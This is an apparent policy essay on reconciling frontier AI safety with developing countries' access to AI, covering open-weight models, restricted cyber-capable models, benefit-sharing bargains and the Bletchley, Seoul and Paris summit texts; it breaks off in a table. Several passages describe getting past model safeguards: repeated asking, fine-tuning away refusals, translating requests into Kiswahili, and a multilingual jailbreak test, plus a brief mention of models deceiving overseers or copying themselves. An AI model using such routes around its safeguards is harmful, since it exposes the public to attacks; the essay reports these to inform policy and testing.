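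The price per request has been falling quickly, but open models can still be far cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of running one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are Chinese open-weight models. The largest open models, however, need more processors than most universities in poor countries own. Smaller models need fewer, but they reach the same capabilities later. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year earlier or less (*Open-weight models*).

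Open weights also let people change a model. A team in Senegal can collect text and speech in Wolof, continue training the downloaded model on it, and keep the result. This is called fine-tuning, and it is the most direct way to help the farmer whose advice tool does not work in her language. Some companies offer fine-tuning on their closed models, but they decide which models can be fine-tuned, on what terms and for how long. According to Dennis and colleagues, building Indian applications on open-source models is a core part of India's national AI programme.

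Users of closed models can lose access quickly, as happened in June 2026. The American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, writes that Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals, so it shut both models down for everyone for almost three weeks. The shutdown began on 12 June, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). Two weeks later, IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reported that Washington would let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Meanwhile, some customers moved to Chinese models, which took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service where developers choose among models.

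A country that relies on open Chinese models depends on Chinese companies for the next version and on American chip designs to run it, but nobody can switch off a model that a ministry has already downloaded.

### Why the safeguards come off

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse harmful requests, uses separate programs to scan what users ask and what the model answers, and can ban an account or withdraw the model altogether. All of these protections except the training depend on the developer's control of the computers that run the model, so they don't apply to a model that users download and run themselves.

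The refusals are part of the model's parameters, so they are included in the released file, but a user can remove them by training the model on further examples. The same technique can teach the model Wolof, so a developer can't easily allow one use and prevent the other, and it can't recall the copies after release. Attackers often don't even need to retrain the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, helped with attacks without refusing.

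The further open models trail closed ones, the later they gain the most dangerous abilities. Epoch AI puts the average gap in general capability since January 2026 at four months. AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. In tests of separate hacking skills, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for the open models AISI tested in 2025. But Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that a newer model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so it is not clear that the gap is still closing.

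A lag of a few months can also hide a large difference in ability if the best models have just improved sharply. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released before Mythos Preview, and AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind those models at exploiting software flaws. Four to seven months is a sensible planning assumption for a ministry, but it does not predict when an open model will match Mythos Preview.

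The danger of an open release depends on what abilities the model adds to those already available. A model that is no better at hacking than those already on the internet gives criminals little, but it may be very useful to a Senegalese university. If a model would give everyone new attack abilities, a developer could withhold or delay it without depriving farmers of anything they need. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes roughly this view. It accepts that released models cannot be contained, but looks for a middle course in tiered release, in which developers open a model to different degrees or in stages.

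This distinction would settle most cases, but not all, because the abilities overlap. Better programming skill helps both a local software company and a hacker. Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. The critic's point is stronger in countries where response teams are small or absent, because they may lack engineers like Hugging Face's who can use a model during an attack.

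Developing countries have little say over which open models are released. Most of the leading ones come from a few Chinese companies, which decide what to publish. Countries such as Zambia and Bolivia get cheap models, and also face criminals made more capable by them, whatever positions their governments take at a summit.

### Who obtained the restricted models

Anthropic took the opposite course with Mythos Preview. It announced the model in April 2026 but did not sell it, because the model could find and exploit serious software flaws by itself. It gave selected organisations access through a scheme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. Business Standard's *Select Indian entities get access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* puts the first group at about 50 partners, who by Anthropic's account found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June Anthropic extended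 the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health services.

OpenAI split access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full cyber functions.

Companies outside the first group began asking for Mythos almost at once. By 17 April three Indian payment firms, One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs, had asked to test it on their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Four days later Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, called for all relevant institutions to have it, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). The restrictions at first excluded banks in rich countries as well as poor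 ones. Index.vn reported that Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, concluded that access to such models had become a geopolitical matter.

Among developing countries, India has the clearest record of obtaining access. In April its finance minister summoned the banks to discuss the threat, and its foreign ministry opened talks with Anthropic. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, and NCIIPC, which protects critical infrastructure, then asked for the model so they could check systems such as banking and power. In June an unnamed official indicated that both agencies had received it, according to The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026). Business Standard's sources said that fewer than ten Indian organisations had access.

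Formal access did not quickly lead to use. In November, IT ministry sources said that CERT-In would only now start experimenting with Mythos, and that this would be "a slow process" (Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*). Perhaps the June report was premature, or perhaps the agency spent five months preparing a safe way to use the model. Its caution is reasonable, since a tool that finds every weakness in a power grid would be a disaster in the wrong hands. But by then about seven months had passed since Anthropic announced the model, which is the upper end of AISI's estimate of the lag. A smaller country would probably have taken longer, since India has a large software industry and a foreign ministry that Anthropic's leaders will talk to.

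Anthropic's choice of partners may depend on politics as well as need. In The Indian Express' *Risk posed by Mythos*, a source close to the company describes a belief within it that "allied democracies need access to defence capabilities". Hospitals in countries on bad terms with Washington are no less vulnerable. According to a report mentioned in the same article, unauthorised people also got around the restriction in its first weeks and reached the model.

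### A ministry that needs a year to patch its systems

An invented example shows what restriction can do for a slow defender. A ministry needs 12 months to patch its systems, meaning to install the updates that repair known flaws. A developer keeps a model with strong hacking abilities for selected users, and comparable abilities become public after four to seven months. The ministry is then exposed for:

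Months exposed = months before work starts + months of work − months until the abilities become public

A negative result means that the ministry finishes in time.

| What the ministry does | Abilities public after 4 months | Abilities public after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Starts only when the abilities become public, 12 months' work | 12 months exposed | 12 months exposed |
| Starts on the day of the restricted release, 12 months' work | 8 months | 5 months |
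| Starts on that day, with help that cuts the work to 6 months | 2 months | none |
| Starts on that day, with help that cuts the work to 4 months | none | none |

Restriction does not help the ministry in the top row, because that ministry uses none of the extra time. In the next row, restriction shortens the exposure but leaves a gap of five to eight months. Closing the gap requires warning the ministry sooner or helping it work faster. The 12 months are an assumption, and real exposure would end gradually. A ministry can remove much of the danger early by first repairing the systems that face the public internet.

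Such delays happen because technicians have to test an update in case it crashes the system, and because many repairs mean taking a service offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Most cyberattacks, according to the same article, use known flaws that the victim has not yet repaired.

The help a ministry needs depends on who wrote the software. If the flaw is in Windows, the ministry can do without Mythos as long as Microsoft uses it, publishes the repair and makes it easy to install. Many of Anthropic's new partners supply software that governments around the world rely on, so Project Glasswing may protect countries that are not part of it. But no supplier abroad will ever examine a tax portal written for one government, so the ministry, or somebody it trusts, has to have the model.

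Publishing a security patch also puts anyone slow to install it at risk. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed, and work out how to exploit the old one. This used to take rare skill. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each of these attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Axios reports that the slowest took under six hours to build.

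Anthropic sells the remedy for the threat it describes, but a result from Epoch AI supports the company's finding. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open model that anyone can download, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

A restricted programme could therefore make some countries less safe. When suppliers release repairs for the flaws that Anthropic's partners found, those who install them are protected, but attackers can use the repairs to learn how to strike those who don't. The ministry that needs 12 months to install them may end up worse off than if nobody had found the flaws, unless attackers would soon have found them themselves. Nobody knows how often they would have, so the net effect is uncertain. Even so, it is clear that such a ministry mostly needs staff,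 testing equipment and advice on which updates to install first. Giving it a model that finds flaws would only add to the repairs it has not made.

Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) therefore asks a useful question about who receives early warnings and who can prepare before a risk spreads. The press coverage in April was a general warning. A ministry could have begun overdue updates that week, but it could not have learned from the coverage which of its own systems were weakest.

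### Exchanging access for safety duties

ICT4Peace (2026), the group that ran the Swiss summit workshop, argues in a July paper that no binding agreement on extreme risks will win broad support unless it also covers access to AI. The proposed bargain, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would leave deployment rules, data policy and much else to national governments.

That treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Under Article II, every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them. Article IV confirms that all members may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes if they follow the treaty's rules against spreading weapons. It also commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful use, with regard for the needs of developing areas. A country that gives up the bomb can therefore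 expect help with reactors, while international inspectors check that it is not diverting nuclear material.

Dennis and colleagues describe how a similar exchange might work for AI. States with leading developers could share computing power, data and training, access to the models, or money from AI profits, on condition that recipients accept safety standards, monitoring and information sharing. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the American government could offer monitored use of private frontier models as well as money. The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with efforts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

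The condition is meant to give governments a reason to adopt safety measures they would otherwise decline. Suppose, for illustration, that registering data centres and reporting incidents would cost a government $10 million a year. This would make the whole world a little safer, but the government's own share of that benefit is worth only $2 million, so it declines. If complying also brings it access worth $15 million, it gains $7 million by joining. The access must be something the country cannot get otherwise, or it would have no reason to comply. Dennis and colleagues concede that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI widely anyway. A free Chinese model a few months behind the frontier also lowers the value of any offer.

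The comparison with nuclear energy is weakest on enforcement. Inspectors can count fuel rods, and a supplier can stop delivering uranium to a state that breaks the agreement. But once a state has the file containing a model's parameters, it can copy the file, pass it on and remove the model's safeguards, and the supplier has nothing left to withhold. A bargain with penalties would therefore have to offer services that the supplier can cut off, such as access through a company's servers or time on a foreign computing cluster. That would leave the recipient as dependent as Anthropic's foreign customers were in June, when they lost access to two models without having broken any promise. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could use this dependence to extract other concessions. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) ask whether sharing would reproduce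 existing imbalances of power.

It is also unclear what most developing countries would give up. A state that could have built a bomb made a real sacrifice by accepting Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Malawi would sacrifice nothing by promising not to train a frontier model. It could offer to regulate local data centres, report incidents or help stop chip smuggling. These offers have some value, but more from India or Brazil than from Malawi, so the poorest countries would have the least bargaining power.

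Moreover, companies control most of what rich states would promise. In April, India's diplomats had to deal with Anthropic's leadership because no government had Mythos to give. Washington showed in June that it can stop an American company from serving foreigners. Making a company serve them cheaply is harder, because its directors answer to shareholders and it may have too little computing power even for its paying customers. A government could buy access and give it away, but the sums so far are small. Dennis and colleagues report that the American export bank authorised nearly $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

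Developing countries also have reason to doubt promises to share technology. Many projects under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, had intellectual property clauses that made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology. Members of the nuclear treaty have long disputed Article IV. India never joined, calling the treaty discriminatory, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by jointly tightening their export controls, and developing members complained that this denied them the peaceful technology Article IV had promised. Both sides have a case, because the suppliers had seen peaceful aid used to make a bomb, while the members who complained had kept their side of the agreement.

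Some things can be shared without asking for anything in return. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and narrow tools for health or farming, which carry little risk of misuse. They also note that the United States shares satellite tracking data with other governments, including China, because a collision in orbit endangers everyone's satellites. Sharing warnings about software flaws also protects other countries, since criminals who take over a hospital's computers in Lagos can use them to attack a bank in Frankfurt. If rich states gave such warnings only to governments that signed a treaty, they would leave those computers open to attack, and patients in Lagos would suffer for their government's decision not to sign.

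## What reconciling the agendas would require, tested on the Bletchley and Seoul texts

Neither Bletchley nor Seoul attempted a bargain like the one in the nuclear treaty. A summit text can link frontier safety to access in more modest ways. The four below differ in how tightly they link the two, and each comes with an invented clause as an example.

| Degree | Invented clause |
|---|---|
| Mention | We will test frontier models for dangerous abilities, mindful of the needs of developing countries. |
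| Parallel clauses | We will test frontier models for dangerous abilities. We will also pay for computing time for universities in developing countries. |
| Linked provision | We will train and pay testers in developing countries to check whether frontier models' safeguards hold in local languages. |
| Exchange | States that register their large data centres and report AI incidents will receive time on a shared computing cluster. |

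A mention changes nothing, since the testers would do the same work if a diplomat deleted the last seven words of the first clause. Parallel clauses provide for work on each agenda, but a later government could drop one and keep the other. A linked provision is harder to split because the same people do both jobs. For example, testers in Nigeria who find that a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Yoruba have exposed a gap that matters everywhere, and they have gained skills that their own ministries can use. In an exchange, each side can withhold its part until the other performs, so both have a reason to comply, but the poorer side may end up dependent on the richer.

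The later degrees are not always better. A text made only of linked provisions would leave out needs unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as a pensioner's right to appeal, which does nothing to stop an engineered virus. Parallel clauses suit such needs if the clauses carry similar weight. The verb is usually a better guide to weight than length, since governments that "resolve" to do something have promised more than governments that "welcome" it.

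The second test is whether a clause specifies who must do what, and by when. "States that use AI responsibly should enjoy its benefits" is worded as an exchange, but it is too vague for anyone to tell whether it had been broken. "By 1 March, Canada and Japan will each give twenty African universities 1,000 hours of computing time" contains no safety commitment, but a university in Lusaka could check on 2 March whether it had received its hours.

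A summit declaration can be specific even without legal force. Ministers at Seoul set themselves a task with a deadline, and so did the companies there. Governments write vaguely so that others will sign, so it may seem unfair to hold a declaration to this standard, but nothing about the form of a summit text forced them to be vague elsewhere.

### One sentence at Bletchley

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is about 1,100 words long. Its signatories wrote that the strongest capabilities of frontier models could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and that they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They then set out "our agenda for addressing frontier AI risk", which has two points. The first is to identify the safety risks that concern them all and build a common scientific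 understanding of them. The second is for each country to develop policies to match, with more openness from frontier developers, evaluation methods, testing tools and expertise inside government.

The Bletchley Declaration mentions developing countries in only one sentence of sixty words, within a paragraph on everyone's role in making AI safe. The signatories welcomed "development-orientated approaches and policies" that could help these countries build AI capacity and grow. They assigned no one to adopt or pay for the policies, set no date, and did not say what the capacity would consist of. On frontier risks, by contrast, they resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation.

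In the second point of the agenda, Kenya and Rwanda agreed, along with Britain and the United States, to develop public expertise on frontier AI. To make this a linked provision, the signatories would have needed only to add that governments with testing teams would train the others. Instead, each country was to build its own expertise, although Rwanda had far less to start with than Britain, which could use the institute it had just launched.

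According to the UK government's summary of the discussions, some participants at the summit ranked access to data and computing power among the most critical enablers of AI safety, presumably because a university must be able to run a large model to test it. But governments had agreed the declaration on the first day, after weeks of drafting, so the discussions could hardly alter it. Participants also listed eight more ambitious policies to take up at later meetings. The first was legal rules for developers and the last was equity, described as the need to ensure that as many people as possible benefited from AI and were protected from its harms.

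The declaration is less open to criticism on present harms, because it did acknowledge them. Its signatories noted that AI was already used in housing, employment, health and justice, and that it posed significant risks there. They also recognised that fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias and privacy needed to be addressed, and called all these issues "critically important". But they committed to no work of their own on these issues. They welcomed the efforts of existing forums, which for the British hosts meant bodies such as the OECD and the G7, and limited the two-point agenda to frontier AI.

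The frontier agenda is not very precise either. The only date it sets is 2024, for another meeting. The exact commitments are in side documents. One is an £80 million programme for Africa with named donors, which was more definite than anything in the declaration. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records another, an agreement on testing new models. Ten countries and the EU joined it on the second day of the summit, along with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The ten did not include India or any African or Latin American country.

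### Two groups at Seoul

Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU met by video on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, reproduces the two texts they endorsed, the Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement of intent on cooperation in safety science. Of these ten rich countries, only Singapore belongs to the Group of 77.

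The leaders' declaration does not contain the words "developing countries". The leaders called for cooperation to bridge "AI and digital divides between and within countries", without proposing how to do it. Because AI would affect every state, they also promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about governing it, but the states that most needed this promise had no part in making it. In the annex, the leaders hoped that coordinated scientific work would lead to the benefits of AI being "shared equitably around the globe", but the annex does not explain how safety research would lead to wider access.

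Ministers met the next day in a larger group, and 27 countries and the EU endorsed their statement. Nine were low- or middle-income countries: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Turkey and Ukraine. Brazil and China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are not on the list. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the final day, records that China attended in person and took part in the discussions on safety.

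The difference between the groups mattered because the leaders' annex led to a lasting institution, the international network of AI safety institutes. Yet endorsing the annex did not determine who could join. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists Kenya, which had not endorsed the annex, among the initial members, but not Germany or Italy, which had. Kenya is still the only low- or middle-income country among the ten members listed by the UK AI Security Institute (2026).

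### What the ministers wrote

The South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as the three values for AI in his opening remarks, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). The ministers organised their statement around the same three values, with six numbered clauses on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. The safety part is more than twice as long as the inclusivity part.

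In the safety clauses, the ministers described two severe risks in some detail. A frontier model might help people outside government develop or obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. India, Kenya and Nigeria thus endorsed a fuller account of loss of control than the one at Bletchley. But the work that follows from it falls mostly to others, because the ministers recognised their role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", and few of the 27 countries had any.

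The ministers' first safety clause is wider and covers current systems as well as frontier ones. It encourages organisations to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts". The word "remedy" matters to people a system has already harmed, such as a claimant wrongly refused a pension. But the ministers did not specify who must provide the remedy, and only encouraged "all relevant actors" to do so.

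The innovation section deals directly with her situation, but it promotes the technology involved. The ministers praised AI for public administration, welfare, education and healthcare, including "automated procedures" that would improve people's experience of public services. In the next sentence they mentioned protecting rights and safety in connection with industry, but they called for no human review or right of appeal in the automated services. A minister could cite this clause when buying a system that cuts people off. If the ministers had moved the remedy from their first safety clause into this one, a single provision would have promoted the technology and protected its users.

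The ministers also committed to "facilitating access to AI-related resources", in particular for small firms, start-ups and universities. This is the closest the statement comes to addressing access in the practical sense of computing power and data. The ministers did not specify in which countries, so a government could keep the promise by helping only its own firms and universities. Another innovation clause encourages low-power chips and models that need fewer resources. Its stated purpose is environmental, but such models would also suit a country with expensive electricity and few processors.

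In the section on inclusivity, the ministers recognised that people should share the benefits of AI equitably. They committed to promoting AI education and digital literacy, and recognised the need for more joint research and training with developing countries. They also sought to encourage those countries to take part in discussions on development goals. The statement as a whole reached the second degree of reconciliation, parallel clauses, but gave one agenda most of the weight. It still went further than the Bletchley text, which had only one sentence on access and no section on it.

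The host's publicity played down that advance. The British press release led with the work on severe risks, then reported that countries had "discussed" the importance of innovation and inclusivity. It did not mention what the ministers had said about research and training with developing countries.

### Testing in languages other than English

One safety clause, 1.6, comes close to a linked provision. In it, the ministers planned for their safety institutes to share good practice and test data, and to work together on safety testing guidelines. They added that this required "testing methodologies considering cultural and linguistic diversity across the globe".

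Developers usually train and check a model's refusals most thoroughly in English. If the refusals fail in Kiswahili, a Kenyan user may receive dangerous advice that an English speaker would not. A criminal anywhere could also exploit the failure by translating a request into Kiswahili and translating the answer back. Testing in Kiswahili therefore helps protect Kenyans from a badly adapted product and people elsewhere from criminals who use the language to bypass the safeguards.

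The clause does less well on precision. It names the institutes as actors and describes a task, but it sets no date, and its wording on language only recognises a need.

Even so, members of the network that grew out of the Seoul annex have run a joint test, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Singapore's institute led it, and Kenya took part along with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan and South Korea. The test closely matches what clause 1.6 describes, though nobody can show that the clause caused it.

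The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations, and "jailbreaking" (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards). Another model assessed the answers, and people checked its judgements. An answer was acceptable if it was safe and relevant.

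On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by up to about 10 to 15 per cent overall. The average difference between the two models was about as large as the widest gap between English and another language, so a ministry choosing a chatbot should care at least as much about which model it buys as about which language its citizens speak.

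Some results were worse than the averages. Defences against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili only about half of at least one model's answers in this category were acceptable. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category. Some Kiswahili answers began with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions. Both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

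The test also supports paying people in developing countries to do this work. The assessing model's ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones, often because it detected the warning but not the harmful advice that followed. Vij and colleagues concluded that human oversight was still necessary. They also found that literal translation was not enough, because prompts need to fit the culture as well as the language. A laboratory in San Francisco can't easily review such answers or adapt the prompts on its own.

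These early results come from one run per language, with two models and few reviewers. Neither model was among the most capable by the time the results appeared. The five categories also left out biological weapons and escape from human oversight, the severe risks that the ministers had described at Seoul. The jailbreaking results are relevant to those risks, because a user who can get round one safeguard may get round another, but the test served ordinary users more directly than frontier safety.

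Membership in the network made a country's languages more likely to be included, because the institutes picked languages in which they had native speakers and expertise. Kiswahili is the only African language on the list, and Kenya was the only African participant. Membership was not always necessary, since the institutes included Telugu, which tens of millions of people speak in southern India, although India did not take part. But no participant represented speakers of Hausa, Amharic or Bengali.

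The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes went further than the ministers had. Members planned to share technical tools with countries "at all levels of development" so that a wider range of people could take part in safety science. This is a linked provision, but it is in a side document, has no deadline either, and applies only "where appropriate". A UK government press release later announced that members had renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety", but testing in many languages fits it at least as well as the old one.

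### Whether the three goals were "inter-related"

Both Seoul groups described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, and the ministers used the word "inter-related" twice. Goals can be related because they conflict, as they do when safety work delays a diagnostic tool that clinics need. The word alone therefore doesn't show that the groups had rejected the view that frontier risk and the needs of developing countries compete, though a generous reader could take it that way.

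To show that the goals support each other, the ministers needed to identify a measure that serves more than one of them. Clause 1.6 does this for safety and inclusivity. Elsewhere the ministers mostly connect the goals only in wording, as when they promised under inclusivity to promote the use of "safe, secure and trustworthy AI technologies". The clauses on training researchers in developing countries do not include training them to test models, and those on severe risks do not include warning governments that lack the staff to find such risks themselves.

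The word may still have been useful, because a Kenyan or Indian official at a later summit could point out that 27 governments had already accepted the connection and ask them to act on it. The gain is modest and depends on an official having the time and standing to ask.

### A deadline for thresholds

The ministers ended their statement with a plan to work with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds for severe risk. A model would cross such a threshold if it would be severely dangerous without measures to reduce the risk. For instance, a government might set the threshold at the point where a model can guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen. The ministers also planned to define the capabilities that could create such dangers, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

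| Clause | Who acts | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, help for developing countries | Nobody named | Welcome policies that could help | None |
| Seoul, severe-risk thresholds | Ministers, with companies, researchers and civil society | Develop proposals on thresholds and dangerous capabilities | Before the Paris summit |
| Seoul 1.6, testing | Safety institutes | Share practice and test data, work on guidelines | None |
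| Seoul 3.2, education and skills | Ministers | Promote AI education and digital literacy | None |
| Seoul 3.3, participation | Ministers | Encourage developing countries to join discussions | None |

The wording is sometimes weaker on the safety side. The ministers wrote only of a plan and an "ambition" for thresholds, whereas they were "committed" to promoting AI education. But one online course would arguably satisfy the education commitment, while fulfilling the plan on thresholds would take a set of proposals on severe-risk thresholds.

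Cost may explain some of this difference. Officials can draft a proposal on thresholds with a few experts and a series of meetings, while a dated promise to train researchers or supply computing power needs money that a finance ministry has to approve. But cost does not explain all of the difference, because the ministers could have asked for proposals on capacity-building by the same deadline and at about the same cost as the proposals on thresholds.

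A date is also useful because the summits have no permanent staff to follow up promises. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, find that the series still relies on agendas set by hosts and on an ad hoc secretariat, which limits its long-term effect on policy. Outsiders could at least see that the Paris statement contained no thresholds, but the promise to bridge the digital divide has no date, so nobody can say when governments have failed to keep it.

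### What the companies promised

The most precise document from Seoul was a side document setting out promises that Britain and South Korea secured from 16 companies. AGORA, an archive of AI policy texts, reproduces it as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the companies are based in the United States, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

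Each company committed to publishing a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would set out the thresholds at which a severe risk from the company's models would be intolerable, how the company would keep the risk below them, and what it would do if it could not. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments were voluntary, but they named the companies, the task and the deadline.

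The companies promised poorer states very little directly. The last good practice on their list was to develop and deploy frontier AI "to help address the world's greatest challenges", which any company can claim to be doing already. Their commitments don't mention prices, languages, computing power or warning foreign governments whose systems are at risk.

Two other practices on the list could help in poor countries as much as in rich ones. The companies said they would develop ways for people to tell whether sound or pictures came from AI, which might help the mother who receives a call in her son's cloned voice. They also said they would report publicly what their models can do, where they fail and what people should not use them for. A health ministry without its own testers could consult such a report before buying a model. The main benefit, however, would be indirect, because there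 would be fewer attacks if the companies kept dangerous abilities out of circulation.

Kenya had no guaranteed say in how much risk was tolerable. The companies would set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and would share details too sensitive to publish with the same kinds of actors. The document defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for the original 16 companies meant the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates or China. A company could choose to include others among its trusted actors, but it had no duty to consult Uganda about a model that could disable a power grid, or to tell Uganda what its testers had found.

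The indirect benefit also depends on the companies keeping their commitments. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a civil society tracker which found, after the February 2025 deadline, that six of the original 16 companies had met the commitments in full, four had met them in part and six had fallen short. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frontier safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. A company that publishes a policy can still set its thresholds too high or ignore them.

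None of the three Chinese signatories is among METR's twelve. METR may count strictly, since its earlier list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, set apart a framework that Samsung had published for AI on its own devices. But the absence of the Chinese companies matters more to poorer countries than a missing policy from IBM would, because one of the three, Zhipu.ai, makes the open-weight GLM models. DeepSeek and the maker of Kimi K3, which also publish their models, are not among the twenty signatories.

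## How Paris and New Delhi put access first, and why frontier risk left the text

The ministers at Seoul had made the Paris summit of February 2025 their deadline for proposals on severe-risk thresholds. The statement governments endorsed in Paris contains neither thresholds nor the word "frontier". Help for developing countries, which came near the end of the Seoul ministers' statement, appears near the top of the Paris one. A year later, in New Delhi, governments left frontier risk out of their declaration altogether.

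### What governments endorsed in Paris

The Paris statement lists six priorities, starting with "promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The second covers safety, but "safe" is only the fifth of seven adjectives describing the AI that governments want. The others are innovation without market concentration, work, sustainability and international cooperation. Governments also stressed "the need and urgency" to narrow inequalities and help developing countries build AI capacity, whereas at Bletchley they had only welcomed policies that could help these countries do so.

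The Paris statement also reported that a group of "founding members" had launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, which would support technical assistance and training in data, model development, computing power, finance and audit. People who learn to audit a model can check it for dangerous abilities as well as for errors such as a rule that wrongly stops a pension, so the platform is the closest the Paris text comes to a linked provision, one measure that serves both safety and access. But the statement does not name the founding members, give a budget or direct the auditors to frontier models.

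The Paris statement has a separate paragraph on safety, about seventy words long. In it, governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. Misinformation is the only risk they named. This nearly reversed the choice of the British hosts in 2023, who had put frontier risk on the agenda and referred misinformation to other forums.

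The job of setting thresholds seems to have passed from ministers to companies. At Seoul, companies had promised to set thresholds for their own models, and governments at Paris "noted" those promises without making any of their own. If officials did draft proposals, none appear in the Paris or New Delhi texts.

The Paris summit did more for people affected by present harms. Governments there called for AI based on human rights and for reflection on gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection. They also planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. None of this gives a claimant a right of appeal, but an official who wanted to create one could cite the text.

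### The words missing from New Delhi

The official version of the New Delhi declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not contain the terms "safety", "risk", "harm", "frontier", "human rights", "developing countries" or "Global South".

Tejas Bharadwaj counted the references to AI safety in each text for the collection by Singh and colleagues. The numbers of governments below come from the official lists.

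| Text | References to AI safety | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU |
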